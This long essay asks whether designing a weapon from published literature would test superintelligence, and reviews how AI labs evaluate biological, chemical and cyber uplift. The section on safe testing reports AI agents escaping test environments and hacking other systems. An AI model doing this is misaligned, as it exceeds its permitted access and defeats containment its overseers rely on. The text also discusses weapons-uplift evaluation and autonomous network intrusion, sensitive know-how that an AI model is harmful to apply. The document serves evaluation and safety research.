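Engineering a weapon looks like a more convincing test of superintelligence than engineering a better enzyme for milk. Governments have kept important details of nuclear weapons secret for eighty years, so the published literature is incomplete. To produce a working weapon from it, a system would have to find the relevant facts among millions of papers, invent whatever they leave out, and fit the parts together. The task would require a combination of synthesis, invention and engineering, which most tests examine separately.

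No standard source seems to propose engineering a weapon from published literature as a test of superintelligence. The nearest well-known claim is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's post "AGI Ruin", which describes the least that a hostile superintelligence could do. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, retells it as an AI inventing molecular machines and killing everyone with them. Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) also connects superintelligence with new weapons, and argues that the technological power it would bring is a bigger danger than the chance of an AI going rogue.

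Both writers reason from superintelligence to weapons. The test requires the opposite inference, from a weapon to superintelligence, which fails if something well short of superintelligence can also produce the weapon.

The answer depends on whether the task is to reproduce a known weapon on paper, build one, or invent a new kind. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) describes five security problems that Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND says AGI could cause. One is a "wonder weapon" that nobody else has. Another is that nonexperts could develop weapons of mass destruction, which need not involve anything new. A design on paper is also very different from a finished weapon.

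### The Nth Country Experiment

People have already tried to design a nuclear weapon on paper under something like exam conditions. In early 1964, four countries had nuclear weapons, and American officials wondered how hard it would be for other countries to build them. To find out, the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, ran an experiment. It asked two physicists with new PhDs and no weapons experience, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design one. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

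The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, has published the surviving records, which describe rules similar to those of AI benchmarks.

| Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The design must have a "militarily significant" yield | Sets the target in advance |
| The physicists use only unclassified sources | Keeps the answer out of their reading |
| They communicate with the supervising committee only in writing | Prevents experts from giving hints with a raised eyebrow |
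| They report what they knew beforehand and any security leaks they notice | Reveals contamination |
| Experienced weapons scientists review the design | Provides expert grading |

The physicists had more than books. They could use the laboratory's computers, and they could describe an experiment in writing and send it through an intermediary to anonymous bomb designers. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the designers calculated the result and sent it back. A country without such experts would have had to do the experiments itself. An AI system given only published text would face a harder test in this respect, although it would have sixty more years of literature to read.

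The laboratory expected the project to take a year. The physicists finished their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. They had chosen the harder of two approaches, partly because it was more interesting, and the reviewers remarked that a real country might care more about quick results. The government still withholds the list of public sources the physicists used, which suggests that knowing what to read was a valuable part of the work.

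Dobson and Selden then toured government offices and laboratories, presenting their work in the style of a television news program. Nobody told them whether the design would have worked until after their last briefing at Livermore. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the project's report, then said that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

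### Did the physicists pass?

The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that verdict. Censors removed almost everything in the report that would show whether the design was sound. In the few remaining sentences of the expert review, the reviewers write that their own calculations, made with weapons software the physicists didn't have, disagreed with two of the physicists' numbers, and that confidence in the predicted yield seemed unwarranted.

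Frank's remark is also vague, and it became public through Dobson's recollection decades later. "The same order of magnitude" could mean anything from about a third of the Hiroshima yield to three times as much, or a wider range if Frank was speaking loosely. Wellerstein suspects the yield would have been fairly small and concludes that "we have no evidence that it was a success".

The records published in 2025 weaken that conclusion. Frank told officials in his introduction to the briefings that the experiment had been a success, and a State Department notice from the time described the design as workable. The verdict therefore no longer depends on Dobson's memory, but it still comes from the laboratory that ran the experiment, and the laboratory's reasons remain secret. The Nuclear Museum describes the outcome as undetermined.

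Even the full report could not settle the matter, because nobody built the weapon. The reviewers had much better software than the physicists, but they were still predicting what a device would do. Such predictions can be badly wrong. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes a 1954 American test on Bikini Atoll in which the explosion was far larger than the bomb's designers expected.

An AI system's design would raise the same difficulty. Reviewers could compare it with secret knowledge and run their own calculations, which is a much better check than a general impression of quality. If they approved it, we would know that they had found no fatal mistake, but we still wouldn't know for certain that the weapon would work.

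### What the paper version shows

If the laboratory was right that the physicists passed, an AI system that did the same would have matched three people at the start of their careers.

When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested not, and said that these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. That makes them very able, but a quarter of a profession is a lot of people. On Google DeepMind's scale of performance, being in the top quartile guarantees only "Competent", the second of the five levels.

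The amount of work was also small. In the earlier example, Google DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence came to 200,000 person-years of expert work, and

200,000 / 3 = about 67,000

times as much work as the physicists did.

A less qualified person, the Princeton undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips, attempted something similar in the late 1970s. He designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources for a research project. Briefly's *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge* recounts that the physicist Freeman Dyson agreed to advise Phillips on the condition that Dyson would not supply classified information. Wellerstein notes that critics had the same doubts about this design as about the Livermore one. The design is therefore weak evidence that an undergraduate can do the task, but it makes the task look even less like a test of superhuman ability.

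Even if an AI finished in an afternoon, that would not make it a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because AI systems already do many particular tasks much faster than people.

The paper version is better evidence of danger than of superintelligence. Physicists this capable are scarce and can refuse to help, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of a model and a thief could make more. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act treats the capacity to help design such weapons as a precursor to superintelligence. The Livermore result suggests this is the wrong reason for concern, since a system could have that capacity without being on the way to superintelligence.

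How much danger a weapon design adds depends on the other obstacles to building the weapon. For nuclear weapons, the main obstacle is getting the nuclear material, as the National Security Archive notes, and a design doesn't provide any. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today, partly because many countries that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to. But if the main obstacle had been the design, there would probably be more.

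### Building a known weapon

Frank himself did not think a design was enough. In the briefings, he recalled the popular belief after the Second World War that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper. He thought most technical people would consider knowledge and understanding much harder to pass on than blueprints.

The physicists did not have to make the nuclear material. The Livermore report estimated that the plants making it would need several hundred staff. If that means 300 people, one year of operation takes 300 person-years, or 100 times the labor that went into the design.

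Some of the difficulty comes from tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), a sociological study based partly on weapons designers' recollections, argues that such knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons. It argues that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world would partly lose the ability to make the weapons, even if every textbook survived. Anyone who wanted to build them again would have to go through something like the original process of invention.

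*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article, gives the historical evidence. At the start of the American project, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff. In June 1945, a spy gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Even with Stalin's full support, Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create the original. British scientists also took longer, although several had worked on the American project.

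These delays don't measure the effect of tacit knowledge alone. The Soviet Union had to produce nuclear material in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Dennis describes a case without this problem in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. When the Livermore laboratory opened in 1952, its scientists had access to all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, and their first two tests failed. However, they were trying to make weapons completely unlike those of Los Alamos, so their failures are better evidence of how hard it is to invent a weapon than of how hard it is to copy one.

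Dennis also reports that American laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that the country had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. These designers needed more training than the three beginners, who succeeded in three person-years, because they were improving an advanced arsenal and had to judge the effects of small changes. The beginners needed only one crude design that worked.

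Dennis thinks missing skills make a weapons program slower, more expensive and more likely to fail in its early stages, but doesn't claim they make a weapon impossible. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people who took short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that countries with successful weapons programs rarely recruited foreign weapons experts and instead sent their own scientists abroad to train, often in peaceful nuclear programs, then brought them home. Much of the necessary skill evidently comes from neighboring fields, though these scientists learned it in laboratories rather than from papers.

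An AI system that took a project from the published literature to a finished weapon would therefore have done something that no country is known to have managed from reading alone. This would be much better evidence of engineering ability than a design on paper. It would still be hard to say how much credit the AI deserved, because people would have to operate the machines and, as in the milk test, skilled staff might correct the instructions without mentioning it. Human organizations have built these weapons many times, so success would show that AI could match a large organization at one job.

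The risk would be far greater than with the paper version, and it would not depend on who deserved the credit.

### Biological weapons programs

The balance between materials and knowledge is different in biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, studied past state and terrorist programs and found that success depended on management, organization and the social environment as well as on the right information and expertise. Secret programs struggled especially, because secrecy stops people from sharing what they learn.

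In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explained that access to technology is a weaker barrier for biological weapons than for nuclear weapons, because biology equipment has so many legitimate uses that it is widely available. She said the main barrier is specialized knowledge, which even excellent civilian scientists lack. At one Soviet facility, leading researchers needed about five years to acquire it, with scientists from an older weapons facility training them. Veterans of the American weapons program told her they had needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough.

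She also said that the veterans she interviewed would first tell her that terrorists could easily make such a weapon. She then asked them to go through the process from beginning to end. At each stage they thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and they eventually admitted that it wasn't so simple. An expert grading an AI's written plan could make the same mistake by mentally filling in steps that a beginner would get wrong.

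After researchers used an AI tool to generate a long list of possible chemical weapons, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objected that they had not made any of them and could not know which ones anyone could make. According to George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, she believes AI does not remove the knowledge barrier, because new tools create new problems that take expertise to solve.

Her historical evidence has limits. The American program ended in 1969 and the Soviet one in the early 1990s, and several of the smaller programs had poorly qualified staff or leaders chosen for loyalty. The smaller programs' failures show that the task is hard for such groups, but not how well a competent group with good advice would do. She also formed her view of AI when models were much weaker than they are now.

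### Can AI supply the missing guidance?

Critics of the tacit-knowledge argument mainly reply that an AI model, unlike a book, can try to answer questions about an experiment that has just gone wrong. Harvard's Belfer Center says that language models can help people troubleshoot their work and can substitute for knowledge that used to take decades of experience. Revill and Jefferson (2023) find that advances in communications technology had already weakened the tacit-knowledge barrier in part before language models.

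In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the most direct attack on the idea of tacit knowledge. They argue that the term covers several separate abilities, each of which can be explained in words. One of their examples is a terrorist with no scientific training who learned complex technical work from the internet and kept solving problems until he succeeded. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a hazardous laboratory task and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that AI could already guide a motivated user.

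Their evidence shows that the models could describe the steps, but not that a beginner could carry them out, which is the point in dispute. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the paper, asks whether AI lowers the barrier or just makes the written part of the work look deceptively easy. The terrorist is also a single case, and we know about him because he succeeded. People who tried something similar and gave up are much less likely to appear in a case study.

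Brent and McKelvey are more convincing when they say that the barrier isn't permanent. Dennis gives the example of a common method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that the machine automates only one step and that people still have to deal with the problems it creates. They can both be right, because a technology can increase the number of people who can do the work without removing every difficulty.

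AI may also be able to put into words skills that experts can't explain. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes using models to infer the unstated rules behind experts' decisions and turn them into steps for novices. The study was not about weapons, and the method requires records of experts at work, which secret weapons programs rarely publish.

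An uplift trial would be a better way to settle the argument, but even a large benefit from AI help would not be a sign of superintelligence. A model that coached a beginner through building a known weapon would have done what an experienced weapons scientist could do. It would be extremely dangerous because it could teach anyone who asked, including people no scientist would agree to help.

### Inventing a new kind of weapon

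Inventing a new kind of weapon from published literature would be the best evidence of intelligence, because there would be no existing design to reconstruct. Human experts have found this very difficult even with secret knowledge and large budgets, as in Livermore's first two tests and the 1954 test that surprised its designers. The Nth Country physicists were confident that their own design needed no explosive test but saw no way to design a more advanced type without one.

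Some critics think literature alone could never be enough. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that a completely new kind of device requires completely new experiments. A far more intelligent system could learn more from less data, but it would still need some.

One possible reply is that humans depend on experiments largely because they make so many mistakes, and that a more careful mind could combine many weak clues in results already published. This is partly right. In the earlier example of a design with 20 essential details, raising the designer's reliability on each detail from 95 to 99.9 percent raises the chance of success on the first attempt from 36 percent to

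0.999^20 = 98 percent.

But suppose that two of the 20 details depend on properties that nobody has measured, and that the best possible inference from existing data gives a 50 percent chance of getting each one right. The chance of success is then

0.999^18 × 0.5^2 = 25 percent,

and no amount of care will improve it. A clever designer might find a design that avoids both unknowns, so the calculation doesn't prove that invention from literature is impossible. It shows that the outcome depends partly on what people happen to have measured, which has nothing to do with the designer's intelligence. A failure would therefore tell us little.

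The argument about experiments is also much weaker for software. Mitre's examples of wonder weapons include advanced cyber capabilities, and a system can test an attack program on a computer in seconds. It could therefore succeed by making an enormous number of attempts, and that success would be weak evidence of what it could do with physical materials.

If a system invented a new kind of physical weapon from the literature alone, and the weapon worked on the first attempt, that would be strong evidence of superhuman engineering. It still wouldn't meet Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, because it would be one achievement in one field. It would also be the most dangerous result, since nobody would have prepared a defense.

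A harmless invention would be equally good evidence of intelligence. A new kind of engine or water filter can require as much synthesis, invention and engineering as a weapon, and examiners can build it and see whether it works. A known weapon has only one real advantage as a test, which is that its details are secret, so a model is less likely to have read them. Unpublished research has the same advantage, as Penadés showed with a question about bacteria. Evaluators need to use a weapon only if they want to assess the danger itself.

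## How is weapons-related ability measured now?

Evaluators test weapons-related ability with substitute tasks, because having an AI system reproduce a known weapon on paper, build one or invent a new one would create some of the harm that the test exists to prevent. The substitutes range from quiz questions that take seconds to laboratory trials that take months. The quick tests are easy to repeat with every new model, but they leave the most doubt about what a person could do with the model's help.

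### Questions about facts and failed experiments

Questions about facts in biology or chemistry provide the weakest evidence, because they test knowledge that is already available in a library. In 2024, Luca Righetti, a researcher now at METR, described results from a harder version with questions that a web search would not answer. Leading models already did as well as PhD students who had an hour per question and could look up anything. Someone with all those answers would still have to turn them into a procedure that works in a particular laboratory.

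Troubleshooting questions are closer to practical work. They describe an experiment that has gone wrong, sometimes with an image, and ask what to do. In 2024, models did much worse than PhD researchers on one set of these questions. Models now do much better than experts on another set, the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221.

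Small differences on this test mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Claude Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55, so the two models swapped places. The gap between the models and the experts is much too large to be explained by changes of this size.

But the score doesn't account for the knowledge and skill of the person asking for help. An expert wrote each question in technical language and included the details that matter. Righetti pointed out that a beginner might not know what to ask, or might lack the practical skill to act on a correct answer.

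### Plans that experts grade

A planning task requires a whole course of action instead of a single answer. Anthropic has two automated planning tasks and considers a score above 0.80 on them notable. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Grading is difficult, however. Anthropic intends to retire a third automated test, in which the model produces a design, because the grading program may reject approaches that would work and pass others that would not.

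Human experts can judge a plan more flexibly, but they disagree with each other. Anthropic asked specialists to work with Claude Mythos 5.1 on dangerous scenarios and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). Two of the three chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. With a panel this small, replacing one reviewer could change the result.

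Anthropic also uses a harmless problem to test whether the model can make up for missing expertise. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant diseases and three did not, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from the specialists. The best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

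Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but every team had the model, so they were guessing. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which have the same problem. In two 16-hour exercises, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, or seven to eight times as long. But no plan in these exercises has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the time saved is not much of an advantage.

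### Righetti's case for harder tests

Righetti's main complaint in 2024 was that failing these tests means a model is probably safe, but passing them doesn't show whether it is dangerous. When a model passes, the company writes a slightly harder test and the same dispute follows. He feared that by 2025 or 2026 models would match experts on every existing test, but decision-makers would still find the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions.

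He proposed working backward from a test that would convince nearly everyone. Beginners would try to complete a whole biology project with a relatively harmless product, half with AI and half with only the internet. This would be both an uplift trial and a full-task test.

Righetti later helped to lead the closest public study so far, which meets some of his demands. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on laboratory skills relevant to virology.

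| Righetti's demand | The 2025 trial |
|---|---|
| Random assignment to AI or internet only | Met |
| Beginners working alone in a real laboratory | Met |
| One project from start to finish | Not met: separate tasks, some of them simplified |
| Participants find their own supplies and use a makeshift laboratory | Not met: a fully equipped laboratory with an inventory |
| About three months and a large prize | Partly met: eight weeks, with hourly pay and a bonus |
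| Agreement in advance on what result would justify action | Partly met: the main outcome was fixed, but not what companies should do about it |

The last demand may be the hardest to meet, because Righetti himself didn't know whether a 5 percent success rate would be alarming enough to justify drastic action or whether it would take 50 percent.

His forecast about experts came true for the troubleshooting questions, but not every company waited for proof of danger. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help with weapons, according to a summary of the model's *System card*. A company that follows this rule can act on fairly weak evidence, but it may also restrict legitimate biologists because of a danger that turns out to be small, so better tests would still help.

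### A trial with 153 beginners

The trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and all had little or no experience of the relevant laboratory work. Researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked through 39 four-hour sessions with nobody to teach them, and the staff who graded their samples did not know who had used AI.

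Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome measured. The table gives this result and the most important others. A ratio above 1 favors AI, and brackets show 95 percent intervals.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Keeping cells alive, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
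| The same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| All three core tasks, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first ratio's interval is so wide that it is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it from 6.6 to about 17 percent. "No significant difference" therefore doesn't mean that AI made no difference.

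The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than anyone expected. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. At the rates that actually occurred, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to 12.3 percent. For an 80 percent chance, each group would need roughly

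n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² = 320 people,

where p₁ is 0.066 and p₂ is 0.123. The 1.645 allows a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.842 gives the 80 percent chance of detection. That is about four times the size of the real groups.

AI seemed to help with keeping cells alive, and participants who had it finished that task about six days sooner. Among all participants, the gap in success rates just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), meaning that a gap at least that large would occur about 6 percent of the time if AI had no effect. Among regular attenders, the P value was 0.025. However, the researchers tested four tasks individually, and if these were independent, chance alone would produce at least one P value of 0.059 or lower about 22 percent of the time.

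Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial. They estimated an 85.5 percent chance that AI helps with a typical task, and their best estimate was that it multiplies the success rate by 1.42. When they divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They chose the pooled model after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The simplest interpretation is that AI gave modest help that was rarely enough for anyone to finish.

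More than half of the beginners in the internet-only group kept their cells alive without a teacher, although people usually learn this skill from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This suggests that some tacit knowledge is easier to pick up by watching than by reading, and that technologies other than AI can spread it. If nearly everyone in both groups had succeeded, the trial would have measured no uplift, but that result should not have reassured anyone.

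Participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. This is a good reason to be careful with the planning exercises, in which many people said they could not have managed without the model.

### Newer models and more skilled users

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the risk from the most capable models. The participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. These models often gave wrong answers on a core task that required computer analysis, which was part of what held the beginners back. Newer models can fix that kind of error even if the participants' laboratory skills don't improve. It is unknown how much this would raise the completion rate, because the same people would still have to do the physical work.

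The participants may also have got less out of the models than they could have. They had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to it. But those who used AI more were not clearly better at keeping cells alive, so more use alone might not have helped.

Experts can tell when an answer is wrong, and they know what to ask next. Anthropic's testers noticed that Claude Mythos 5.1 tended to present optimistic plans and revise them only when someone objected. Users who knew how to object caught its mistakes, while others kept working from them. The same model could therefore give an expert more useful help than it gives a beginner, even though the expert needs less, and a trial of beginners can't measure that difference.

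In some ways the trial was easier than a real project. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks. A beginner who completed every task would still have been a long way from managing a whole project alone. But a determined group could spend far more than the 156 hours offered to each participant.

### Known weapons and new ones

AI companies have to decide what to do with this evidence before they release a model. Most set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons.

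A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if a well-funded team could use it to develop new weapons without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle.

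CB-1 is about how many people could do something that experts can already do. CB-2 is about work that hardly anyone can do now. It still falls far short of a test for superintelligence, because a model could cross that threshold by matching one outstanding specialist in one field.

Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model has reached CB-1, but it treats its recent models as if they had. These include Claude Mythos 5.1 and, according to the September system card for Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 because it rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. EurekaBench and TASTE found much the same weaknesses in harmless research. In November, Anthropic also judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public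 Claude Fable 5.2, but has looser safeguards for approved organizations.

Anthropic has changed its higher threshold, CB-2. In April 2026, it covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of that month's Anthropic system card. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but said this was much less clear than before. It accepted that the model could significantly help well-resourced groups without safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) announced an updated threshold in August.

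By September the definition no longer required damage beyond that of past catastrophes, which made it easier to meet. But it also became harder to meet in another way, because a model now has to replace a rare expert rather than just give significant help. The new definition is easier to test, since evaluators can compare a model with a specialist but can't test how many people a weapon would kill. Still, rewriting a threshold soon after calling a result close is awkward for a company, even if it has good reasons.

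Mowshowitz agrees that Claude Mythos 5.2 didn't cross CB-2, but asks what score would have counted as crossing it. In his account, Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up a little, and judges by feel. He expects some future model to bring a sudden change, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

The earlier example of a design with 20 essential details gives this worry some support. A rise from 95 to 99.9 percent on a test of single details looks modest, but it raises the chance that the whole design works the first time from 36 to 98 percent. To predict this jump from the single-detail scores alone, an evaluator would need to know how many details there were and whether people could correct mistakes along the way. Experts who rate each model against the last one could easily miss it too.

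### Computer security

In computer security, evaluators can avoid much of this guesswork by building a simulated network and letting the model attack it. The attack is a real sequence of actions with a definite result, and it harms nobody as long as the simulation is sealed off. Evaluators can also repeat it many times, whereas the beginners' trial took eight weeks and its results appeared six months after it ended, when companies had already replaced most of the models in it.

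The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs tests of this kind. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

AISI then built harder networks. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no route that its designers deliberately left open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed in all 12 only about one time in 20, so the real rate is probably higher. The quickest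 run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

This is close to the kind of jump that Mowshowitz worries about. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy gave no hint that a model released a few months later would succeed every time. A test with many separate challenges showed a more gradual change between the same two generations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by an outside evaluation company, reports these success rates:

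| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels don't reliably predict how well an AI system will do. But the table shows that the older model had some of the necessary ability, and that even the newer one has limits. Partial scores like these, or AISI's count of completed steps, can give some warning, unlike a full-task test with only a yes-or-no result.

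A model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. AISI considers its own result consistent with a Critical rating for both Astra models.

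The definition concerns real systems, but Zero Energy is a simulation that differs from them in important ways. It had no security team watching for intruders, and a setup error gave the models a head start. AISI also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results don't reflect how the public versions perform. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

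## How can dangerous abilities be tested safely?

Testing an attack in a simulated network like AISI's is safe only if the model can't escape. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems, and the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December 2026, according to Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report.

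Biology and chemistry have no equally good simulation. Tests in these fields are more convincing the closer they come to producing a weapon, and a conclusive test would produce one.

Written tests have a milder version of the same problem. A correct answer to a dangerous question is an information hazard, a risk that arises from true information becoming known. Someone has to store the answer, and a grader has to read it and know enough to judge it. Wrong answers are mostly harmless, so the hazard grows with the model's score and is greatest for the models evaluators most need to understand.

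They have several ways to reduce the risk, and most real tests combine a few of them.

| Precaution | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Use a harmless stand-in | The result may not carry over to the dangerous task |
| Test the parts separately | Nobody sees whether the model can put them together |
| Stop before the hazardous step | That step may be the hardest |
| Keep the questions unpublished | Outsiders can't tell whether the questions are any good |
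| Use graders with security clearance | Few people qualify |
| Let a government run the test in secret | The public has to trust the government |
| Publish only the conclusions | Readers can't check the reasoning, and may guess the secret anyway |

### Harmless stand-ins

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual method, in which evaluators measure a model on proxy tasks and infer how close it is to a capability threshold. This inference is difficult partly because thresholds can be fairly abstract. If a threshold concerns "significant help" with a weapon, for example, it isn't obvious what score on a harmless task should cause concern.

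The lactose-free milk test would be a good substitute in some ways, because improving an enzyme takes reading, design and the ability to learn from failed experiments, as more dangerous biology does. But companies and universities have published freely about milk enzymes for decades, while weapons programs have published very little, so a model might do well on the milk test mainly because the literature is so good.

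Stand-ins can also be easier than they look. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that models can solve some tests based on biological sequences by using simple statistics, such as sequence length. If the dangerous examples in a test are longer than the ordinary ones, a program that only measures length will score well without using any biology. Evaluators can check for this by running such a program on the test. If it scores as well as the AI, the test has not measured what they wanted.

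*BioFirewall* (2026) describes software that screens genetic designs produced by AI agents. Its developers used safe substitutes in all their hazard tests. One test set contains 100 substitutes for dangerous sequences and 100 ordinary sequences. The developers scored the software against outside definitions of danger, because a program scored against its own definitions would always do well. They also left the test sequences out of the public release, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

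Even a perfect score on a set like this leaves some doubt. A program that caught all 100 substitutes could still have a true miss rate of up to about 3 percent, because

0.97^100 = 4.8 percent,

so a program with that miss rate would get a perfect score about one time in 20. A bigger set would reduce this uncertainty, but it wouldn't help if real dangerous sequences differ from the substitutes in some way that matters.

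*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to calculate whether a stand-in is close enough to the real task. Evaluators rate both tasks on a list of features and combine the ratings into a similarity score, S. The chance that results on the stand-in will track results on the real task well enough is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁S))),

where β₀ and β₁ are numbers that evaluators would estimate from past cases. The worked example in biology has S = 0.78, β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59, which gives P = 88 percent.

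These values are only illustrative. Oddly, they give a stand-in with nothing in common with the real task (S = 0) a 68 percent chance of being valid, and a perfect match (S = 1) only a 91 percent chance. To estimate realistic values, evaluators would need results from both the stand-in and the real task in many such pairs. For dangerous tasks, collecting those data would require running the very tests that the stand-ins were supposed to replace. Evaluators could use pairs of harmless tasks instead, such as planning an enzyme and then making it, but they would have to assume that dangerous projects follow the same pattern.

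### Five stages at 90 percent

Evaluators can also test the steps of a dangerous project separately, without ever combining them. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, recommends choosing tasks that match the steps in a pathway to harm, so that evaluators can estimate a model's chance of completing the whole pathway. It also recommends minimizing information hazards and specifying exactly which humans the model is compared with.

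The estimate is harder than it sounds. Suppose a project has five stages and a model passes each one 90 percent of the time. If the failures are independent and any one of them ruins the project, the chance of completing it is

0.9^5 = 59 percent.

Now suppose the model notices each failure and can retry the stage once. It fails a stage only if both attempts fail, which happens 1 percent of the time, so the chance becomes

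0.99^5 = 95 percent.

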